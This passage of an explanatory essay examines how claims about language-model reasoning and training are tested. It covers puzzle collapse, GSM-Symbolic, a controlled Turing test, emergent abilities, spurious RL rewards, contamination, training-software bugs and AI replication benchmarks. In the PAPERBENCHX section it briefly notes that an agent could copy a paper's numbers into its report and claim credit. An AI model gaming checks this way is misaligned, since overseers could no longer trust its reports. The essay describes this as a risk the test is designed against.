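The last two columns of the table suggest that the collapse could instead come from occasional errors adding up. A model that gets 99% of moves right usually solves five disks and almost never solves ten, though its accuracy on each move is the same. Shojaee and colleagues reject a related explanation, that randomness in choosing tokens causes the errors, because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at temperature zero. But a model can make occasional errors at temperature zero too. Better evidence against a constant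 error rate is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. With a constant rate, the first error should come at about the same point on average.

The temperature experiment also showed that one setting can greatly change the point at which a model collapses. On the block puzzle, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at four blocks at temperature zero, but not until 30 with normal random sampling. Lawsen separately criticized this puzzle because its instructions asked for the shortest solution, which is very hard to find in general, while the grader accepted any valid one. A model that followed the instructions may have worked on a harder problem than the one it was graded on.

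To remove the problem of length, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials for each number of disks from three to ten, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns began to struggle at four disks, and in most trials they moved disks back and forth legally without ever finishing. So the length of a single answer doesn't explain the collapse, though slips can add up across many short answers as they do in one long one.

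Lawsen also asked several models for a short program to solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were correct, although Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate the success rate precisely. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs probably appear in the training data, and that letting a model use tools would reveal little about its own reasoning. Both sides can be right, because the models could state the method, from memory or otherwise, but couldn't write out hundreds of moves themselves without a mistake.

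Whether the second fact matters depends on what someone wants to build. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the Tower of Hanoi into small steps for language models. It solved 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without an error. This shows that a system built from language models can handle a task this long, and it is consistent with the finding that one model working alone fails at eight disks.

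The river puzzle had a more serious flaw. It has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat has three seats, but the original experiment included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues have removed those cases but maintain that their conclusion stands, because most of their models already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

That failure was real, but not all reasoning models shared it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and a two-seat boat, the same puzzle on which the models tested by the Apple team had failed. It also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and four seats, which takes 197 crossings but hardly any thought. Two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats without any actor leaving their own agent. That method doesn't work with three seats, because two pairs don't fit in the boat,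 and Gemini often failed with three seats and only four or five pairs. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty, as Lawsen had also argued.

The experiments show that several reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably write out long solutions to the Tower of Hanoi, even when the solutions fitted easily into their answers. They don't establish a fundamental barrier to reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues also didn't give people the same puzzles under the same rules, so it's unclear how many people could dictate 255 moves without a mistake.

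### Changing the names and numbers

Several members of the Apple team had already made a similar claim, using a different kind of experiment. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the GSM8K school problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template in 50 ways to make 5,000 new problems, and tested 25 models. Every version of a problem requires the same reasoning steps, so, as with GSM1k, a model that relies on memory or surface patterns should do worse on the new problems.

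Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the centre of their scores on the new ones. Changing only the names had a small effect, and changing the numbers had a larger one. Scores also varied between the 50 sets of new problems, by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The largest drops, of up to 65 points, came from a separate experiment that added an irrelevant clause to each problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

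*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 re-analysis by Ivanova and colleagues on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, found that much of this evidence was weaker than it looked. The variation between sets is unsurprising, because each set has only 100 problems. For a model that gets 80% right, the standard error of its score on one set is 4 percentage points, and its best and worst scores on 50 independent sets would typically differ by about 18 points. The observed gaps were smaller, presumably because all the sets share the same 100 templates.

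The drop from the original problems was statistically significant for only three of the 25 models, and a fourth model did significantly better on the new problems. Ivanova and colleagues also looked for a common trend, using one model from each of seven families because related models don't count as independent evidence. The results are weak evidence of a general decline. If there were no real difference, a trend at least this consistent would arise about 5% of the time for the largest models in each family and 8% for the smallest.

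A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, but with only 100 original problems, the first score has a standard error of more than 3 points. Ivanova and colleagues had only the published totals, so they couldn't compare each new problem with its original.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, made that comparison by running 20 of the models again and using a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. They found significant changes for eight models, before any correction for testing 20 models at once. Mirzadeh and colleagues were therefore right about some models, but the other 12 showed no significant change.

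The control condition was also flawed, because the new numbers were larger. In the one template that *GSM-Symbolic* prints in full, the original problem has 62 toys, but the template allows only 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that if Phi-3.5-mini set up the sums for that template perfectly, it would get them all right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. If other templates have the same problem, arithmetic errors could account for most of this model's drop in accuracy. For Meta's Llama3-8B, the same change in numbers made a difference of less than one percentage point.

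Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers were larger across the whole set, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. When they adjusted for the size of the numbers, four of the eight significant changes were no longer significant. They also changed the form of the answer to find out why each of the eight models did worse:

- Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a small program and a computer did the sums, so it probably set up the problems correctly and then miscalculated.
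- Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when it first listed the given quantities, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what.
- Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B did worse only with the original prompt, and larger numbers had little or no effect on them. Długosz and colleagues could explain this only by patterns learned from the training data.

The team admits that these explanations are guesses from behaviour, and all the models have fewer than 30 billion parameters. Still, if the same drop has at least three plausible causes in different models, it can't support a single conclusion about how language models reason.

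The irrelevant clauses seemed to be stronger evidence. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse with them. GPT-4o, one of the strongest, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. In 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested whether the clauses were irrelevant. Apple hadn't released its problems with added clauses, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 945 problems. With these, the models' scores dropped about as much as in the original experiment.

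They then had GPT-5.5 check all 945 clauses, and it judged only 117 to be truly irrelevant. It accepted a clause about days off in an earlier month than the one in the question, but rejected one saying that some of a basketball player's three-point shots had later turned out to be worth two, which a sensible reader might well take into account. On the 117 problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 2 points, which could be chance. GPT-4o was the version available when Apple ran its test, so later progress can't explain its recovery.

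The filter kept only the most obviously irrelevant clauses, so it may have removed some that mislead models but not people. For example, it removed a clause about what the same bags had weighed last season, which most people would probably ignore. A second check by Claude Opus kept 36% of the clauses, and the drop was still too small to distinguish from zero. The best test would be to give people the same problems. If a clause changed their answers too, it was ambiguous.

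So current models don't show the large drop on clearly worded problems, and *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) classifies five of nine published claims about reasoning as expired. The design is still useful, but the number ranges in *GSM-Symbolic* should have included the original values.

### A Turing test with control conditions

An experiment meant to show that a system has an ability needs controls too. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran this test for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), with students and with people they recruited online. Each questioner chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided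 which was human.

Jones and Bergen assigned the systems at random, so that no system got the more gullible questioners. They also preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collected the data. This prevented them from trying several analyses and reporting the most striking one. As a control, they included ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules, such as turning a statement into a question. If ELIZA had done as well as the people, the questioners would have been unable to recognise even a crude machine, and passing the test would not have been evidence of ability.

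Some models got only brief instructions. Others also got a persona prompt, which told them to behave like a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. This is how often questioners took each system for the human:

| System | Judged human |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
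| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

A system that questioners can't tell from a person would score 50%. With the persona, Llama's score was not significantly different from 50%, while GPT-4.5 scored significantly higher than the real people.

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score. A tester who had tried only the brief instructions would have reported that GPT-4.5 fails the Turing test, even though it can pass with a different prompt. Similarly, GPT-4o's score of 21% doesn't show that it can't pass, because Jones and Bergen didn't give it the persona.

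The experiment compares the machine with a person directly, since both face the same questioner for the same five minutes. It is good evidence that GPT-4.5, with a suitable prompt, can pass for a human in a short chat with ordinary people. The median conversation had only eight messages, and the experiment doesn't show that the model could fool an expert or pass for a human for an hour.

Passing a Turing test doesn't prove that a model thinks or understands. Questioners often relied on small talk and on how natural the replies sounded, so the test measures how well a system meets people's expectations of a human. Questioners picked the system over the actual person 73% of the time, which suggests that it matched their idea of a human better than the person did. This ability is the relevant one for some purposes, such as estimating the risk of fraud by chatbots.

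### When the scoring rule creates a jump

Researchers also make claims about when an ability appears. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and models above a certain size suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Such jumps would be worrying because nobody could predict what the next model could do by studying earlier ones.

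Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits, and the grader gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p¹⁰:

| Digits right | Whole answers right |
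| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left-hand column rises fairly steadily, but the right-hand column stays near zero and then rises sharply. By the same arithmetic, a steady error rate can cause a sudden drop in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models of several sizes. When they scored arithmetic answers by the number of changes needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size. Larger test sets also showed that the small models did slightly better than chance, where a short test had recorded zero. Across BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option highest. The team also produced sudden jumps in image-recognition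 networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

This is strong evidence that many of the jumps came from the measurement, though Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim that a real jump could never happen. Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that, on some tasks, the probability models gave to the correct answer was rising before the scores did. The jumps still matter, because a model's usefulness can jump even if its underlying skill grows steadily. An accountant, for example, has no use for a sum with nine correct digits out of ten. A smooth measure helps with forecasts only if someone knows beforehand how it translates into success on the whole task.

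A tester can guard against this error by reporting both a strict score and one that gives partial credit. If the strict score jumps while the partial-credit score rises steadily, the jump is probably due to the strict scoring rule. If both jump at the same model size, something in the model may really have changed.

### How often researchers take these precautions

*Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (Adrian de Wynter, 2025) assessed over 2,000 works on language models from 2020 to 2024 against common standards of good research, such as statistical tests and reproducibility. It found that claims about reasoning abilities had become more common in papers without human evaluation. Researchers had also increasingly used language models as graders, which saves time but adds another system whose judgement someone has to check.

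Statistical tests may be getting rarer as well. Długosz and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Garces Arias and colleagues, who found that researchers evaluating text written by language models used such tests less and less between 2022 and 2024. According to de Wynter, the checklists that conferences require authors to fill in reduce some of these problems but aren't enough to keep research careful when everyone is in a hurry to publish.

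## When does a new training method deserve credit for a better score?

Many papers claim that a model can do something and also credit a new training method for it. "Method M improves reasoning" is a causal claim, so it needs a control, which here is the same model trained without M. M's inventors usually set up both sides of the comparison, and they have a reason to put more effort into their own method than into the control.

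Suppose a model scores 50% before training with M and 60% afterwards. M may deserve the ten points, but there are other possible explanations:

| Other explanation | Precaution |
| --- | --- |
| The rival method had poor settings | Tune the baseline as carefully as M |
| The prompt or answer format held the untrained model back | Test both models in the same harness, one that suits both |
| One run was lucky | Repeat the training and the test with several seeds |
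| M exploits a quirk of one model | Try models from more than one family |
| Training helped the model recall the test's answers | Use questions the model can't have seen |
| Only one part of M matters | Remove the parts one at a time |

Researchers can use too weak a baseline without being dishonest, for instance if they tune their own method for weeks but copy the old method's settings from another paper. The disputes over min-p sampling (a rule for choosing tokens) and AI-designed chip layouts also involve complaints about baselines.

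A seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, so if two runs differ only in their seeds, any difference in their results is due to chance. Testing one trained model ten times shows how much its score varies, but not whether repeating the training would produce an equally good model, so researchers also need to train with several seeds.

### Random rewards that seemed to work

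Much of the reasoning research of 2025 used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the known solution, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Many academic groups tested new versions of this method on Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct reward with worse and worse substitutes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, and tested it on the 500 competition problems of MATH-500. The untrained model scored 49.4%. After 300 training steps, it had gained this much:

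| What earned a reward | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

So a reward that contained no information about mathematics produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The figures differ between the two versions of the study. In the first, released in May 2025, random rewards raised the score by 15.8 points and correct rewards by 24.6, according to *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects article by Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the study. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards* gives 150 training steps for that version. The gain from rewarding boxed answers fell from 19.8 points in the first version to 13.8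 in the second.

Other model families, including Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo, mostly gained nothing from random or wrong rewards, or got worse. Shao and colleagues also tried two recently published methods that need few or no correct answers. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on the others. A researcher who had tested such a method only on Qwen could easily have credited it with a gain that random rewards would also have produced.

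Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers. It does this in 65% of them, although it can't run the code and has to make up the output. It got 60.9% of the answers with code right, but only 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose above 90%.

To test whether the code was a cause, Shao and colleagues forced every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised the score by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points, so the habit helps only models that are good at it. Then they removed the habit by withholding the reward from any answer that contained Python. Rewarding boxed answers no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers helped as much as before on MATH-500. The code is therefore only part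 of the explanation, and they present it as a case study.

### Was the starting score too low?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared each paper's starting scores with scores that Qwen's developers or independent testers had published for the same untrained models. In most of the papers, the starting score was so low that the true gain was unclear. In several, the trained model did worse than the untrained one had done in a proper test. Possible causes of the low starting scores include the wrong answer format, an unsuitable temperature, a short output limit and software that failed to find the answer in the model's text.

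For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they took a starting score of 64.3% from Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, a study that Prabhu had co-written. Other ways of prompting the untrained model also give much more than 49.4%:

| Version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 score (%) | Tested by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, default prompt | 49.4 | Shao and colleagues |
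| Untrained, standardised settings | 64.3 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Untrained, answers start with the Python sentence | 64.4 | Shao and colleagues |
| Untrained, meaningless filler text as the prompt | about 69 | Shao and colleagues |
| Trained with random rewards | 70.8 | Shao and colleagues |
| Trained with correct rewards | 78.5 | Shao and colleagues |
| Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version | 82.9 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |

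The scores of 70.8 and 64.3 come from different harnesses, so the 6.5-point difference may not be the gain from random rewards. If the better harness also raised the trained model's score by 15 points, the gain would be as large as before. Checking this requires testing the trained model in the better harness, but Chandak and colleagues compared only published numbers. They asked researchers to release trained models and their individual answers so that others could run the test.

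The Spurious Rewards team replied with more tests. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that the effect of the rewards held up with several prompts. It also reports that placing filler text, the dummy Latin that typesetters use, around each question raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, more than any sensible prompt the team tried. The gain from random rewards can therefore be repeatable even though a user could get nearly all of it by changing the prompt. Training with correct rewards still raises the score about ten points more than the best of these prompts.

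Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the experiment and also found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model did much better without the chat template, the standard wrapping that marks a text as a user's message. Its earlier training had not included this template. Its score after reinforcement learning was roughly the same as its original score without the template. Much of the effect of reinforcement learning may therefore have been to adapt the model to the template.

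### Had the model seen the questions?

Wu and colleagues thought that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had also memorized MATH-500. They gave it the first 60% of each problem and had it generate the rest. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, without being given the full question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen model came out, Qwen completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly.

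This is strong evidence of contamination, because the newer problems control for good guessing. Lambert had suggested a milder form, in which Qwen's developers trained it on questions with the same wording as the test but different numbers. That could explain why the model does so well when someone changes the numbers in a problem, but it doesn't easily explain how the model could reproduce more than half of the endings exactly.

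Qwen's memory of the questions doesn't prove that random rewards work by bringing back memorised answers, because the gain might instead come from Qwen's greater skill at mathematics. To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a program that generates sums of up to 20 steps from random numbers, so no model can have seen them before. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step sums and tested it on 300 others, then did the same with ten-step sums. Exact answers often had many decimal places, so the model earned more reward the closer its answer came to the correct one.

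Correct rewards improved the model steadily until it overtook the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. This suggests that reinforcement learning with correct rewards can do more than bring out answers the model already gives occasionally. Random rewards made training unstable and brought little or no gain, and rewarding the worst answers quickly ruined the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500.

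Their clean test also differs from MATH-500 in content, since it consists entirely of long arithmetic. A model that can't run its code may gain little from writing code for such sums, so the code explanation would also fit the failure of random rewards there. Shao and colleagues also tested on AIME 2025, which is a closer comparison because it consists of competition problems, and it is newer than all their models. Random and wrong rewards had each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 the substitute rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This supports the contamination explanation, though scores on tests as short as AIME are noisy.

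*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the model for the cause of the better score and identifies layers that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. It treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which would include any that the model had actually learned to solve.

### Does the algorithm favour familiar answers?

None of this explains how rewards assigned by coin toss can move a model in any direction. The experiments used an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem, for example 16. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable. With random rewards, each answer is as likely to be made more probable as less probable, so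 on average the changes should cancel out.

Shao and colleagues argue that the effects of random rewards don't quite cancel out because of clipping, a rule that limits how far each token's probability can move in one round, typically to 20% in either direction. Rewards stop affecting a token once it has become more than 20% more probable, and penalties stop affecting it once it has become more than 20% less probable. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 85%. It can't become 20% more probable, because that would take it to 102%, so only the limit on penalties can apply to it. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens even likelier. If the answers a model is most likely to give are usually correct, whether from skill or from memory, this raises its score.

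When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the gain disappeared. But they also found that training without clipping was very unstable, and that some runs improved a lot by chance.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared GRPO with two algorithms that follow the rewards without such shortcuts. With random rewards, these two left the model's score flat, as the theory predicts, while GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another. With correct rewards, the two algorithms raised the score. The researchers also tried GRPO on a toy problem with two equally good options and no language model. It drifted towards whichever option had been more likely at the start, which supports the idea that the algorithm itself favours options that are already likely.

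In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result on clipping. In their repeated runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards often helped without clipping, and adding clipping could lower the score. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, which they considered too few to teach the model anything. They propose that random rewards help models that are already strong on a task because most of the answers rewarded by chance are then correct anyway.

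Chen and colleagues also dispute that contamination is the cause, because a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers also improved. Without clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% before training broke down. But they also write that the models behind this version show contamination on MATH-500, which weakens this evidence.

The dispute over clipping is still open, and a handful of runs per setting can't resolve it when the seed alone can decide whether a score rises or falls. Under any of these explanations, training drew on abilities the model already had, since random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. The original team, Shao and colleagues, first suggested that training "must somehow be surfacing useful reasoning representations". In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability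 improvements". The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at ICML in 2026 recommends runs with random or wrong rewards as a standard control. This control takes little compute and sets a demanding test, because a new reward has to outperform a random one on the same model.

Lambert warns against applying these results to all reinforcement learning. Leading companies use far more computing power for it than academic groups do, and he expects training at that scale to teach models new behaviour.

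### Which gains survive a standard test

Hochlehnert and colleagues downloaded the trained models from many recent papers and tested them all in one harness, on the same type of machine and with suitable settings for each model. A comparison of published numbers can't control the testing conditions this way.

They first measured how much a score can change when the model doesn't. They tested nine models with 20 seeds each, and a single model's score on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points between seeds. Changing the temperature could also change a score by up to 15 points. On five computer clusters with different hardware, one model's average on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points. Switching between two testing programs usually mattered less, but it changed one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%. They therefore recommend running small tests with at least ten seeds.

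They then compared the trained models with their starting points, using ten seeds on AIME and three on MATH-500. These are some of the averages:

| Starting model | Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | None | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| | Open-RS2 (reinforcement) | 31.3 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| | STILL-3 (reinforcement) | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
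| | DeepScaleR (reinforcement) | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| | Oat-Zero (reinforcement) | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| | LIMR (reinforcement) | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| | OpenThinker (imitation) | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

The small DeepSeek model had already learned to reason by imitating a larger one, and reinforcement learning after that mostly added little. The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but these disappeared in the standard test. Hochlehnert and colleagues think that, of the methods tried on this model, only DeepScaleR produced a robust improvement.

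That verdict may be a little harsh. One of their charts compares each method's average with the spread of single runs of the untrained model, but an average of ten runs is much more precise than a single run. The published spreads imply a standard error of about 2.3 points for STILL-3's 6.0-point gain on AIME 2024, so random variation in the answers is unlikely to explain it. The gain may still be specific to those 30 questions, as STILL-3 gained only 1.7 points on AIME 2025.

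Reinforcement learning clearly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, even from the higher starting score of 64.3%. But the gains on AIME 2024 disappeared on AIME 2025, and Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored higher on MATH-500 than any of these models. Another method, Open Reasoner Zero, beat the instruction-tuned version of its starting model on five of six tests.

Training by imitation, in which a model learns to copy worked solutions, held up best, including on the newer problems. This doesn't show that imitation is better in general, because the solutions came from much stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1, and the other models didn't have that help. Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested finished models, so their ten seeds can't show how often the training would succeed if repeated.

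### A lead that came from software bugs

Reasoning models are usually trained first by imitation (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then by reinforcement learning (RL). A series of papers claimed that mixing the two works better. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the claimed advantage to two bugs in widely used training software.

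Graphics processors often can't hold a whole batch of training examples, so the software splits the batch into pieces, adds up the corrections from each piece and then updates the model. In one common configuration of DeepSpeed, a popular training library, the software used only the corrections from the first piece and discarded the rest without warning. The other bug gave tokens in short pieces too much weight, because the software averaged each piece separately and then averaged the results. If one piece has 100 tokens and another has 900, each token in the short piece counts nine times as much as one in the long piece.

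Limozin and colleagues repaired the bugs separately and together, with three training seeds each, and measured the average score on six tests:

| Software used for imitation training | Average score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Only the averaging repaired | 49.1 |
| Only the lost corrections repaired | 53.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| Separately written software | 53.8 |

This is a good example of removing parts one at a time. The lost corrections account for most of the damage, and results from the separate software confirm that the repaired version is right. The DeepSpeed bug weakened only the baseline, because the mixed methods ran on other software that never had it. Rerunning the original experiments with the original code would have given the same wrong result, so only a replication with different software could reveal the error.

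A third cause was poor tuning of the baseline. In the paper that introduced SRFT, one of the mixed methods, the imitation-only baseline had a learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update) ten times lower than other teams used. Better settings raised the baseline's score by 5.5 points and cut SRFT's lead from 7.6 points to 2.1.

When its first stage was done properly, the usual recipe averaged 57.0% on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2% for SRFT, the best mixed method. A version with a tenth of the reinforcement steps scored 55.6% and used less computing power than the two mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues ran themselves. On Llama-3.1-8B, the full recipe scored 43.7%, compared with 21.5% for the best mixed method. Earlier papers had reported that this Llama model couldn't follow the full instructions used for Qwen. After correct training it could, so the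 bugs probably caused that false report as well.

The new comparison also has weaknesses. The scores for three of the five mixed methods come from the original papers, and the other two methods had only one training run each. One of those two, LUFFY, scored 46.3% in the rerun and 50.1% in its own paper, so the rerun's conditions may have suited it less well, though even 50.1% is far below 57.0%. On tests outside mathematics, SRFT led 62.5% to 59.9%. Limozin and colleagues point out that a mixed stage might still help if it came after proper imitation training, which none of the papers had tried.

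### Can AI agents take over replication?

Checks like these take weeks of skilled work and a lot of computing time, so few people do them. AI agents could do many more if they were able to turn a paper into a working experiment. PaperBench was the first well-known test of this ability. *NatureBench* (2026) describes it as a test in which agents have to rebuild machine-learning papers from scratch, with grading criteria that draw on advice from the original authors. In April 2025, the best agent scored 21.0%.

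Newer tests cover other sciences. *PRBench* (March 2026) has 30 tasks from physics papers. The best agent scored 34%, and no agent reproduced a result completely. The agents often understood the method but got the numbers wrong.

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), published in October by UniPat AI, has 93 tasks from fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics. An agent gets a paper, a description of the result to reproduce and the specialised software it needs. It has 4 to 72 hours to hand in a program that runs the whole experiment. The testers delete all the agent's results, run the program on a clean machine and grade only the new results. An agent therefore gets no credit for copying a number from the paper into its report.

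The testers tried ten combinations of model and harness, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Average scores ranged from 27.5% to 59.1%. A task counted as fully reproduced only if it scored above 90%. The best combination fully reproduced 13 of the 93 tasks, and 71 tasks were not fully reproduced by any combination. The agents often built and ran a reasonable model of the experiment but then failed to show that its results supported the paper's claim. The scores may be biased because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested, also judged the criteria that need scientific interpretation.

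None of the tasks use papers on AI training, so the results are weak evidence of how well an agent would replicate *Spurious Rewards*. The tasks also cover only findings that experts had already reproduced. This makes the test fair but leaves out the harder part of a replicator's job, recognising false claims.

For now, an agent's failure to replicate a paper is weak evidence against it. Suppose half of all published results are correct, and an agent fully reproduces 14% of the correct ones and none of the others. If it fails on one paper, the probability that the result is correct falls only from 50% to 46%. A success would be much more informative, provided that somebody reruns the agent's program and checks that it actually carries out the experiment.

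## How can one test whether AI is useful for real work?

An agent that fully reproduces only 14% of the papers it attempts could still save a researcher time, depending on how long it takes to instruct the agent and check its work. Suppose a job takes a person T hours, instructing and checking the agent takes c hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person does the whole job by hand. Trying the agent first then takes c + (1 − p)T hours on average, which is less than T only if c is less than pT. With p = 14% and an 80-hour job, the agent saves time on average if instructing and checking it takes less than about 11 hours.

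Benchmarks estimate p, but usefulness also depends on c and T, which vary with the people and the job. A test of usefulness therefore has to compare work done with the system to the same work done without it. Weaker designs omit this comparison or replace it with a guess.

### Porting a program in eleven days

The simplest evidence is a demonstration. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude while it translated 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. Programmers using Zig must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

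Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for errors. Bun's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they ran on the new version unchanged. Sumner accepted the port after it passed every test on six platforms, with more than a million individual checks on some of them.

The port almost certainly works. Willison (2026) examined a copy of Claude Code and found that it contained Bun 1.4.0, a version its makers hadn't officially released. But the port introduced errors even though it passed the tests. Sumner lists 19, all since fixed. In one case, the translated code put a necessary step inside a debugging check. Rust leaves such checks out of the finished program, so the step was left out too.

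Sumner estimates that, without AI, the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun and is well placed to judge, but also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. Nobody can check the estimate, because no team also did the port without AI.

Three engineer-years may also be the wrong baseline. Sumner says the team would never have spent a year on a port and would have kept fixing bugs one by one. The benefit is then how much better the Rust version is than a Zig version with more bugs fixed. In one test, building the same project 2,000 times used 6,745 megabytes of memory in the old Zig version and 609 in the Rust version. That benefit has to be weighed against about $165,000 of AI use at list prices and the work that followed the 11 days, including 11 rounds of security review. Eight weeks after accepting the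 port, the team still offered it only as a preview.

A single success doesn't show how often such projects succeed. People rarely write about the ports they abandon, and few programs have such thorough tests.

### Would a maintainer accept the fix?

A tester can also show AI-written work to the people who would have to use or maintain it. In March 2026, METR did this with patches for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had found that this benchmark's tests reject some correct fixes. METR studied the opposite error, in which patches pass the tests but a real project wouldn't want them.

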